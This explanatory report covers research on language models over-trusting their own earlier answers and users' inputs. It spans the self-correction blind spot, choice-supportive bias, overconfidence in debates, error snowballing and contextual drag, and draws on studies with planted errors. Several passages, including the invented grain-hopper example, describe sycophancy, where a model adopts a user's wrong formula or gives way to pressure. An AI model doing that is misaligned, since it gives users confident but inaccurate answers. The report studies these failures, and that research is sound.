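# How language models over-trust their own earlier answers and their users' inputs, and miss conflicts in long contexts

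## How a model reads a conversation, and what counts as over-trust

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment based on the text so far, selects one, appends it, and repeats until the reply is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that write code or search the web. A model's output depends heavily on its context, which is all the text it receives for the next reply: the user's messages, any documents, and its own earlier replies. Some of that text is often wrong, because users misremember formulas, documents go out of date, and an earlier reply may contain a mistake.

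Researchers have documented three connected failures in how models handle such material. Models keep or build on their own earlier mistakes, reason from a user's wrong inputs instead of questioning them, and answer from contradictory sources without noticing the conflict, or at least without mentioning it. They can also make the opposite error, giving up a right answer or rejecting a true correction.

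### From messages to one sequence of tokens

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that a program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. A template then turns the list into continuous text, adds special tokens to mark where messages begin and end, and usually finishes with a marker that opens an assistant message for the model to write. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

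Each passage in a conversation has a label called its role. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists four roles for chat: system (instructions, persona, descriptions of tools), user (input from outside), assistant (the model's earlier outputs) and tool (the results of tool calls). A role is only a rough guide to who wrote the passage. If a user pastes in a newspaper article, the journalist's words are labeled as user input.

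A model retains nothing between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the standard interface stateless because the developer's program sends the whole history with every request. Services can store the history for the developer, but according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, OpenAI still bills every earlier token in a stored chain as input. The model therefore reads its own earlier replies as input text, distinguished from the rest only by a label. That label doesn't guarantee that the model wrote the text. Anthropic's guide allows developers to insert synthetic assistant messages and, on some models, to write the first words of a reply and let the model finish it. "Prior output" therefore covers both what a model wrote earlier and what the context only labels as its own.

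A model can read only as much of a conversation as fits in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Several recent Claude models have a window of a million tokens, enough for several long novels. The same page says that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows.

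Many models also write out their reasoning before the final answer. This reasoning trace takes up room in the context window like any other text. Whether it is still there at the next turn depends on the product. Anthropic's newer Opus and Sonnet models keep earlier traces by default, while for older ones the interface removes them. Training recipes also differ, and the one in XTuner's *Chat Template Description* deletes all reasoning from a training conversation except the last piece. Once a trace is gone, the context still holds the earlier conclusion, but not the steps that led to it or any sign of how shaky they were.

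In pre-training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of documents. Post-training then uses example answers and rewards to turn this text predictor into an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. That is a theory about what happens inside the model. It is less disputable that the model still continues a text after post-training, and that the text now includes lines labelled as its own.

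The label's effect on internal representations varies between models. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same message under the assistant, user and system labels in 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the internal representations set the assistant version apart from the other two. Only seven identified the assistant-labelled message as their own when asked who had written it, and those seven relied on the label to do so. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with probability 0.77 for text under the assistant label and at most 0.07 for the same text under the other labels. When the researchers overwrote the few internal directions that encode the assistant label, the recognition disappeared.

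### One conversation, three failures

An invented example shows how the failures connect. A farmer pastes the data sheet of a grain hopper into a chat and asks how often to clean it. The model answers correctly. The farmer then describes the hopper as a cone with a radius of 1 metre and a height of 1.5 metres, says that the volume of a cone is half the base area times the height (it is actually one third), and asks how much grain the hopper holds. The model multiplies 3.14 square metres by 1.5 metres, halves the product and answers 2.36 cubic metres. The farmer thinks this sounds high and asks whether the model is sure. The model rechecks the multiplication and confirms the figure. Page three of the data sheet, which has been in the context since the first message, gives the capacity as 1.57 cubic metres.

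The model's arithmetic is correct throughout, but it adopted the farmer's wrong formula even though it could have stated the right one itself. Some such cases are sycophancy, which is agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. Others may simply come from treating whatever a question asserts as part of the problem. By the time the farmer expresses doubt, the context contains both the formula that yields 2.36 and 2.36 itself, labeled as the model's answer. If the model checks its answer with the same formula, it will get 2.36 again. The data sheet would have resolved the doubt, but the last question doesn't refer to it.

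Leading models would probably catch an error this crude. The experiments use subtler ones, or weaker models, or very long contexts.

### Why reliance on the context is usually right

The model had good reason to trust the farmer, because only the farmer knows the hopper's dimensions and what the question is for. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points out that context also makes up for incomplete or outdated training.

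Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested how much the conversation history helps, using logged conversations between real users and chatbots. Four models answered later turns with either the full history or various shortened versions, and GPT-5 judged the replies. Deleting the whole history made the replies substantially worse, even though 36.4% of the users' turns needed no earlier context. But replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. This suggests that the models needed the users' earlier messages but usually only the gist of their own replies.

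### Over-trust and under-trust

Over-trust means giving a passage more weight than its reliability warrants, and under-trust means giving it less. Earlier research used similar terms for people's trust in machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguished misuse, where people rely on a machine inappropriately, from disuse, where they reject what it can do. Research on self-driving cars, such as Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, uses "overtrust" and "distrust" for drivers whose trust does not match what the car can do. This report applies the idea to a language model's reliance on the text in its context.

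The weight a hint deserves can be defined exactly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) considers a question with four options and a source that gives a hint by naming one of them. The source names the right option with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. It therefore names option C with probability *r* if C is right and (1 − *r*)/3 if C is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a hint naming C should multiply the odds on C by 3*r*/(1 − *r*), and the logarithm of that factor is the hint's weight. If the source is right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance, the factor is 1 and the hint should change nothing. Below 25%, the hint counts against C. At 95%, it multiplies the odds by 57.

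Two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, fell far short of this standard. Both moved towards the hinted answer even when the source's stated accuracy was 25% or 0%. Between stated accuracies of 5% and 95%, the weight should have risen by 5.89, but it rose by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. A suggestion from the user's dog shifted the log-odds by 2 or more on average, enough to raise an option from 25% to about 71%. Even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" shifted them by about 0.44. The calculation assumes that a model accepts the stated accuracy, and larger models may behave better, but there is no obvious reason to move towards a source that is always wrong. Both models moved away from an option when a professor ruled it out, so they could use negative evidence when the prompt made it explicit.

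*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with distinguishing between misjudging how reliable a source is and judging it correctly but failing to act on that judgement. The farmer's model had to judge reliability for itself, but the prompt in the dog experiment supplied it, so the second failure is the more likely explanation there.

A reporter's reliability also limits how much a report should change the odds. For a choice between two possibilities, *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives the maximum change in log-odds as log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the reporter's reliability. A report from someone who is right four times in five can multiply the odds by at most four, however conclusive the reported evidence is. By the same logic, the figure of 2.36 cubic metres deserves no more trust than the formula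 behind it, and checking it with the same formula adds no support.

Models may have trouble noticing when they over-trust an earlier answer. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes what a model believes from how firmly it believes it, and measures firmness by how far sixteen new observations move the model. The nine open-weight models in the study kept an answer without the evidence behind it, and worked out how firmly to hold it each time by rereading the text. If the context contains only a confidently stated figure, a model has little basis for deciding how firmly to hold it.

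Models can also trust too little. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested how seven models decide when to rely on an imperfect partner and when to pay for a check. The scenarios stated the costs, so the best choice could be computed. In 32 cases where a check was not worth its price, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Across all models, 61 of the 108 needless checks could not have reduced later costs even if they had been free. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, chose optimally at every stage in 314 of the 324 main scenarios, so at least one model can calibrate its reliance when the rules are clear.

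Models sometimes trust documents too little and sometimes too much. Augenstein notes that they often ignore a context that conflicts with what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work on six models that found the reverse. In over 60% of cases, placing a passage before a question, even an irrelevant passage, led the models to disregard an answer they otherwise gave correctly. General advice to trust the context less, or more, would make one of these problems worse.

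### Telling over-trust from ignorance and invention

If a model accepts the farmer's formula because it never learned the volume of a cone, its error is ignorance. To call an error over-trust, we have to show that the model could have avoided it. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) tests this by asking each of 1,000 questions in four versions: with no added context, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint, and with irrelevant text. Among the questions each model answered correctly on its own, the misleading hint led to wrong answers on 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 35.0% for the small Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.5's accuracy stayed at 96% when irrelevant text was added, so extra text alone does not explain the errors. The test includes correct hints because a model that ignored all context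 would look perfectly robust if every hint were false.

Not every use of the term meets this test. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) reports over-trust in small models that followed outdated notes in 92% to 100% of cases, but the same models scored at chance without the notes, so they had no better information to use. Another condition gives stronger evidence because it placed the correct value right beside the outdated one. The two smallest models still followed the outdated value half the time, while the two larger ones almost never did.

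In hallucination, by contrast, the model invents something that has no source in the context. If it then relies on the invention in later replies, that is over-trust in prior output. Huang and colleagues describe a model that made up a false fact about a novel in one reply and carried it through later ones. In their sample of GPT-5.2's replies, material from earlier assistant messages distorted 104 of 729 turns (14.3%), and 27 of these involved a false fact carried forward. The rate is an estimate, because another language model did the counting and the researchers reviewed only part of it.

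### Why experimenters plant errors

Much of the evidence on these failures comes from planted errors, which experimenters place in the context under the user's label or the model's. This is easy to do because the interface accepts assistant messages that the model never wrote. The experimenter knows where the error is and what the right answer would be, and can change the error's label without changing its text.

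In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted false claims such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's own reasoning and asked it to audit the work. In other runs, they presented the identical claim as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in a memory block. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the most effective of these outside labels raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. This gap is known as the self-correction blind spot. Inability can't fully explain it, since the same models rejected the same words under a different label. However, the measure counts only explicit rejections, and models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the planted mistake. Part of the gain also came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, whatever the label.

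A planted error may also be one that the model would rarely make, and therefore easier for it to spot than its usual mistakes. Even so, labelling text as the model's own can lead the model to treat it that way, even when the text is clearly unlike its writing. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated filler, the model in one case apologised for the "garbage text" in them. Natural mistakes avoid the problem of foreign text, but they cluster on questions that are hard for the model, so a failure to correct one could come from either over-trust or inability.

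## Keeping an answer once it has been given

When the farmer asked whether it was sure, the model confirmed its figure of 2.36 cubic metres. At least four behaviours could explain that reply. The model may have failed to notice the error. It may have declined to change its answer, whether or not it noticed the error. It may have become more confident in the figure because the figure was now in the context. Or it may have argued for the figure, giving reasons it would not have given before committing to it. Most experiments measure one of these behaviours without ruling out the others.

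A model can be much better at noticing its errors than at correcting them, or the reverse. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured the two abilities separately in three models. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its own errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, so it must have corrected many errors without flagging them, presumably by working the problem out again. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three, corrected the smallest share, 16.7%. It answered 94% of questions correctly, so the ones it got wrong were probably the hardest, and its correction rate is based on few errors.

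*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier models, found that a model's explanation of its mistake can diverge from its accuracy and confidence in other, independent sessions. A fluent defence of an answer is therefore weak evidence of how confident the model would be in that answer if asked again in a new session.

### One error under two labels

To separate over-trust from inability to correct an error, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the first case, the model writes a fresh reply to a message containing the question and the wrong answer. In the second, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues from the wrong answer. For example, when the user proposed 3 as the sum of 1 and 1, the model objected and gave 2. When the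 model's own reply began with "The answer is 3", it ended its turn without correcting the error.

Tsui counts how often a model reaches the right final answer in each version, and defines the self-correction blind spot as:

**blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error labelled as the model's ÷ accuracy with the error labelled as the user's)**

Suppose a model corrects 80 of 100 errors under the user's label and 20 of 100 under its own. The ratio is 0.25 and the blind spot is 75%, so the model loses three quarters of its demonstrated ability to correct these errors when the label changes. A much weaker model that corrects 8 and 2 errors also has a blind spot of 75%, so the figure is hard to interpret without the two rates. A blind spot of zero means the label makes no difference, and a negative one means the model does better with its own errors. If a model never corrects the error under the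 user's label, Tsui sets the blind spot to zero, because there is no ability to lose.

The benchmark has three sets of errors. The first contains 286 trivial questions like the sum above, with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round. The second contains 1,313 school-level word problems, with mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solutions. The third contains 448 harder mathematics problems, with mistakes that language models had made, though not necessarily the model under test. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that answered without a separate reasoning phase. Four of them were Qwen3 models, which had been trained to reason but ran with their reasoning mode switched off. Most commercial services don't let a tester write the beginning of a reply, but Tsui could test two Claude models this way, and found average blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku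 and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Share of right final answers | 14 open models, user's label | 14 open models, model's label | Claude Sonnet 4, user's label | Claude Sonnet 4, model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 99.7% | 42.7% |
| School word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 97.4% | 65.5% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 87.7% | 57.6% |

When text was labelled as its own, Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on the easiest questions, where ignorance is least likely to explain the failures. The open models also varied widely around their averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%.

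The two versions of the test differ in the error's position in the conversation as well as its label. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to start a new reply and say something about it, but when the error is in its own reply, the model can stop, which is normal after a complete answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary label and position independently.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, every condition ended with the same request to audit the reasoning, so the model always had an occasion to look again. Llama-3.3-70B still named the planted arithmetic error in none of 30 tasks when the error appeared only in its own reasoning. When the same claim also appeared in a memory block, the model named the error in 86.7% of tasks. Repetition alone doesn't explain the difference, because in a control run, a second copy of the claim inside the model's own reasoning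 raised the rate by only 6.7 percentage points, which could have been chance.

Chen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, with problems the model had already solved correctly. A false claim planted in Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning ended up in its final answer about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the same claim was labeled as coming from an outside source. The label therefore affected the answer itself, not just whether the model commented on the mistake. But the samples were small, and the main experiment included only tasks in which the model had already let the error pass once, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use.

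### Planted errors and natural ones

One objection to both studies is that the models had not made these mistakes themselves. A planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one, but it could also bias the results in the opposite direction, because a program that continues text may follow a crude error with more crude text.

Tsui's reply uses errors that several small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, had made themselves and left uncorrected. The formula is uninformative for these errors because the models' accuracy under their own label is zero by definition, so any accuracy above zero under the user's label would produce a blind spot of 100%. Tsui instead measured the share of errors that a model caught when the same error was presented as the user's. That share was between 4.3% and 10.8%, depending on the model and the dataset.

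These percentages are shares of all the errors, but 64.5% is a share of only the errors that a model can correct under the user's label, so the two can't be compared directly. Tsui treats the lower figures as a minimum for the errors that the models knew enough to catch. A model might have the knowledge and still miss the error under the user's label.

Even as a minimum, the result is uncertain. The samples ranged from 76 to 274 errors, and one of the lower estimates was 5.3%, plus or minus 5.1 points. A model also sometimes answers correctly on a new attempt without recognising its earlier mistake, and testing the models on the question alone would have shown how often. The models missed roughly nine in ten errors under both labels, many of which were probably too difficult for them to catch. When Tsui left out the olympiad-level problems from one of the datasets, the models caught between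 10.5% and 12.5% of the errors.

The reply therefore shows that some natural errors behave like the planted ones, but not that most do. For this reason, Tsui describes 64.5% as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. Some evidence also suggests that planted errors understate the effect of authorship. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, tended to rate code as more correct when it was presented as something they had just written than when they saw it in a fresh context. The effect was strongest when they really had written the code.

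Whether a model reasons before it answers matters at least as much as where the errors came from. In Tsui's tests, models that reasoned at length first had small blind spots, and some had negative ones. On the school word problems, Llama-3.3-70B had a blind spot of 68.9%, while a version trained further on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces had one of −3.1%. Tsui attributes the difference largely to training data that contains mistakes and their corrections. But reasoning training isn't always enough. The Qwen3 models still had a blind spot when their reasoning mode was off.

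Chen and colleagues found something similar when they tested DeepSeek-R1 itself, which named the planted error in all 57 trials, whatever the label. Their June 2026 study tested models from 2024 and 2025, so it confirms the effect of the label but doesn't give figures for newer models. Most leading models now reason before they answer, and 64.5% is probably much too high for them.

### Seeing one's own first answer

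A model may also keep an answer that is right, or that nobody has shown to be wrong, merely because the answer is visible. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using an experiment that would be impossible with people. A model retains nothing between requests, so the researchers could record its first answer and then ask again as though it had never answered.

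The researchers mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They asked it 2,000 questions about the latitude of a city, each with two options, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They chose the incorrect options so that the model would be right about three quarters of the time. They took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, after rescaling them to match its actual accuracy as closely as possible.

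A second prompt showed either Gemma's first answer or the letters "xx" in its place. The prompt also described an adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer matched Gemma's first answer, differed from it, or was also blanked out. The adviser did not exist, and the researchers wrote its answer to suit each condition. Gemma then gave its final answer.

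Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Gemma never changed a visible answer when the adviser agreed with it or gave no advice.

Gemma's confidence scores are better evidence of a problem than its low rate of change, since switching answers without new information would just be inconsistent. When Gemma saw neither its answer nor any advice, its confidence matched the ideal value almost exactly on average. When it saw only its own answer, its confidence exceeded the ideal by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it had learned nothing new about the city. People similarly rate an option more highly once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias.

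Three further experiments narrow down the cause:

- **Copying.** Gemma might have repeated the visible answer without considering the question again. To check, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the false answer 74.5% of the time and its genuine answer 8.8% of the time, so it did process the question, although it let about a quarter of the false answers stand.
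- **Text over memory.** Gemma might favour anything written in the context over what it has to recall from training. The researchers therefore invented cities and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the evidence was in the context. The bias persisted, with changes in 17.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.
- **Authorship.** When the prompt attributed the visible first answer to a different model, the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

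The last result closely matches the blind spot, since in both cases models treat the same words differently depending on who appears to have written them. It is also evidence against simple anchoring, in which any number or option in the text would shift the final answer towards it.

The experiment's finding is limited because Gemma answered immediately, without any working, so its first answer contained nothing it couldn't quickly reproduce. If a model has reasoned for several minutes and the context keeps only the conclusion, that conclusion carries information the model couldn't quickly reproduce, and giving it some extra weight would be justified.

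Kumaran and colleagues found the same preference for a visible answer in GPT-4o and in o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so reasoning training didn't remove it in that model. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports that models could also judge or describe options in ways that favoured their earlier choices. The study covered 19 models and used tasks adapted from research on people.

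### How far advice should move a model

Kumaran and colleagues found more than stubbornness when they studied how the models responded to advice. They compared each change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes.

Suppose a model is 75% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends option A. If B is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. The probability that B is right and the adviser says A is therefore 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225. If A is right, the adviser is correct, and the probability of that combination is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The adviser did say A, so only these two cases remain, and the model's confidence in B should be:

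**0.225 ÷ (0.225 + 0.175) = 0.5625, or about 0.56**

The model should be much less sure than before, but it should keep its answer. In general, on a two-option question, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The calculation treats the adviser's mistakes as independent of the model's. According to the prompt, both had trained on the same dataset, and if they shared some mistakes, the correct figure would be somewhat higher than 0.56.

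When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched far too readily. If an adviser with a stated accuracy of 70% disagreed, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence was at least about 0.96. That threshold should have been 0.70. For a stated accuracy of 60%, the threshold was 0.92. At 50%, which is chance here, the advice should have changed nothing, yet Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 0.77. Gemma was not perfectly consistent, so it would have made some of these switches without advice, but that can't explain a threshold of 0.96.

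On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. Advice that agreed with the first answer moved it 1.095 times as far, which is almost correct. In the example, the average overreaction to opposing advice would turn a justified drop of 0.19 into one of about 0.48. Confidence in B would fall to 0.27 instead of 0.56, and the model would abandon an answer it should have kept.

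The same arithmetic shows how a model can favor its own earlier answer and still give too much weight to opposing advice. When Gemma could see its first answer, opposing advice had about twice its proper effect, after the researchers accounted for the boost from seeing the answer. In the example, the boost adds 0.21 to the initial 0.75 and the advice subtracts about 0.38, which leaves 0.58 or 0.59. This is very close to the correct 0.56 only because the two errors nearly cancel. The example applies averages to a single case, so the match is only illustrative, but the measured results show the same pattern. Against opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was 0.30 too low when its answer was hidden and only 0.09 too high when it was visible.

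Which error a user sees depends on what the user writes. If the farmer asks only "are you sure?", the model has no rival answer to consider, and seeing its earlier figure of 2.36 may make it more confident in that figure. If the farmer adds that a neighbour got 1.57, the model may overreact and abandon 2.36, even if 2.36 is correct. Hiding earlier answers would remove the first problem but worsen the second. In the experiment, hiding them raised the rate of switching under opposing advice from 39.2% to 85.0%, even when the advice deserved little weight.

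Kumaran and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may partly explain the overreaction, since training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential. They doubt that it is the whole explanation. If it were, the models should also give too much weight to agreement, and seeing their own earlier answer should not make them more likely to keep it. The first argument depends on how broadly one defines sycophancy, since giving way to criticism is perhaps its most familiar form. The second is stronger, because the effect of seeing the answer appeared even when there was no advice to defer to.

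### Growing more confident while arguing

The experiments so far don't cover the fourth behaviour, arguing for an answer. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions over three rounds. After each of its speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100. When models debated a different model, their average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3% over the debate. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides ended with an estimate of at least 75%, although their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%.

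A difference in skill can't explain such figures when a model debates an identical copy of itself. The two copies' chances of winning must add up to 100%, regardless of the motion or the judge, so their estimates should average 50%. They averaged 64.1% after the opening speeches and 75.2% after the closing ones. When the prompt stated that each model's chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%.

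That last rise is hard to interpret. The starting average of 50.0% combined models that were underconfident, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36%, with models that were overconfident, such as GPT-4o mini at 57%. Part of the increase may come from the underconfident models moving back towards the middle. Most of it also occurred between the first and second speeches, and the further change by the end was too small to distinguish from chance. Still, the final average was above one half, and the 11-point rise without the reminder is harder to dismiss.

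Each model made its estimate after writing its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so the latest argument in its context was always its own. This might inflate the estimate, but it was true in every round, so it doesn't by itself explain why confidence kept rising. A one-sided reading of the debate may explain more. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to explicitly consider how the opponent could win, confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%.

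The debaters did not choose their positions, and they bet on whether they would win, not on whether the motion was true. A model might think its case persuasive and still believe the motion was false, so the study can't show that arguing for an answer makes a model believe it. Humans can also start out overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average. The debates add to the work on visible answers by showing that a model's confidence can rise as objections accumulate in the context, provided the model is also writing rebuttals to them. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma read the opposing view without writing a defence, and the disagreement lowered its confidence too much.

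Prasad and Nguyen found no correlation between a model's overconfidence and whether it was a reasoning model. The reasoning model QwQ-32B began its debates against other models with 78.8% confidence, higher than all but one of the others. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that readily corrects arithmetic mistakes in its own reply will also judge accurately how well it is doing in a debate.

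## How earlier mistakes lead to new ones

A mistake can shape a model's later work even if the model never defends it. Suppose the farmer asks how many 50-litre sacks of grain will fill the hopper, instead of asking whether the model is sure. The model divides its earlier answer of 2.36 cubic metres by the size of a sack and answers 48, when the hopper needs only 32. Endorsement means keeping an answer when challenged or arguing for it. Influence is broader because it includes using the answer, as the model does here, and it can persist even after the model has called the answer wrong.

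Zhang, Press and colleagues gave the problem an early name, snowballing, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). One early error leads to others as the text goes on. A model may carry a single wrong value through many steps that are otherwise correct, or a mistake already in its context may make it more likely to make new ones. The final answer is wrong in both cases, so an experiment has to score each step separately to tell them apart.

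*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gives a simple example of a model carrying forward an error in its earlier output. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, kept a ledger for 400 steps. For each record, it wrote a line with a running count, a code and the sum of two numbers. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of the model's lines, about 100 steps in, so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs, Serval added a reminder of the correct count before every later message, and the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

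The model kept count by adding one to the last number, which is a sensible method, but the last number was wrong. It could have found the error by counting the records in its context, but nothing prompted it to. The model's own mistakes also persisted. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in every run. The reported rates imply that the first mistake came after about 140 steps on average, and that nearly every later line was wrong.

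### Errors that make further errors more likely

If a model's running count stays 10 too high, the model has made one mistake, however many lines repeat it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model also makes more new mistakes once its context contains old ones, an effect they called self-conditioning.

The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives common five-letter words values between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's value to a running total and replies with the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an error that carries forward is counted only once. For example, if the total should be 25 but the model has written 35, and the next word is worth 10, then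 45 counts as correct.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Some decline is inevitable, because small risks add up. If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability *p*, its chance of getting through *t* turns without a mistake is *p* multiplied by itself *t* times. The chance falls to one half after *H* turns, where:

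**H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)**

A model with 99% accuracy per turn has an even chance of getting through about 69 turns (*H* ≈ 69). At about 95.5%, *H* is only 15. Both figures are for constant accuracy, but when Sinha and colleagues scored individual turns, they found that accuracy fell as the runs grew longer.

The decline could come from the length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers wrote the model's side of the history themselves, varying the share of wrong totals while keeping the length and format the same, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss since the first turn is due to length if the history has no errors, and any further loss as the share of errors rises is due to the errors.

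Both effects appeared. Larger models handled length much better, and three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a history with no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, so greater size had largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

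The Qwen3 models' reasoning mode solved the problem in this task. When the researchers switched it on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Prompting a model to write out its working was not enough, even when the researchers added working to the altered history.

A running sum is very different from what agents do in practice, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, which sets research questions, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running-sum results. An agent may repeat a mistake because it can't do the step at all, and a record of the run doesn't show what it would have done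 with a history free of mistakes.

### The pull of a failed attempt

A failed solution to a mathematics problem gives a model a method to imitate, which a wrong total does not. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how reading a failed solution affects a model's own attempt at the same problem. They used 11 reasoning models and 8 sets of problems: four from mathematics competitions, two of science and general-knowledge questions, one on understanding code, and a number puzzle. Because of cost, they tested proprietary models only on the mathematics sets.

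The prompt contained one or two failed drafts and an instruction to check each one before writing a new solution. The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each set. The researchers kept only problems that those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The table gives average accuracy across the four mathematics competitions for six of the models.

| Model | No draft | One failed draft | Two failed drafts |
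|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

Most of the open models lost between 10 and 20 points, and GPT-OSS-20B lost about 30. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost no more than about three. The four competitions had only 60 problems in total, so drops that small could be due to chance. The two models also had an easier test than the others, because the failed drafts came from weaker models, whose mistakes were probably easier for a strong model to see. These results don't show how GPT-5 would do with its own failed attempts.

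Size gave uneven protection. GPT-OSS-120B lost less than half as much as GPT-OSS-20B after one draft, but Qwen3-32B lost slightly more than Qwen3-8B.

Contextual drag doesn't depend on a model recognising its own work, since the drafts mostly came from other models. This distinguishes it from the self-correction blind spot. It also affects models that revise their own work. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B answer a problem, then repeatedly read its latest answer and try again, and its accuracy gradually declined. When the model instead made several independent attempts and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

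Correct earlier drafts generally helped the models, so a model that ignored every draft would lose that benefit.

### How close a new answer stays to the draft

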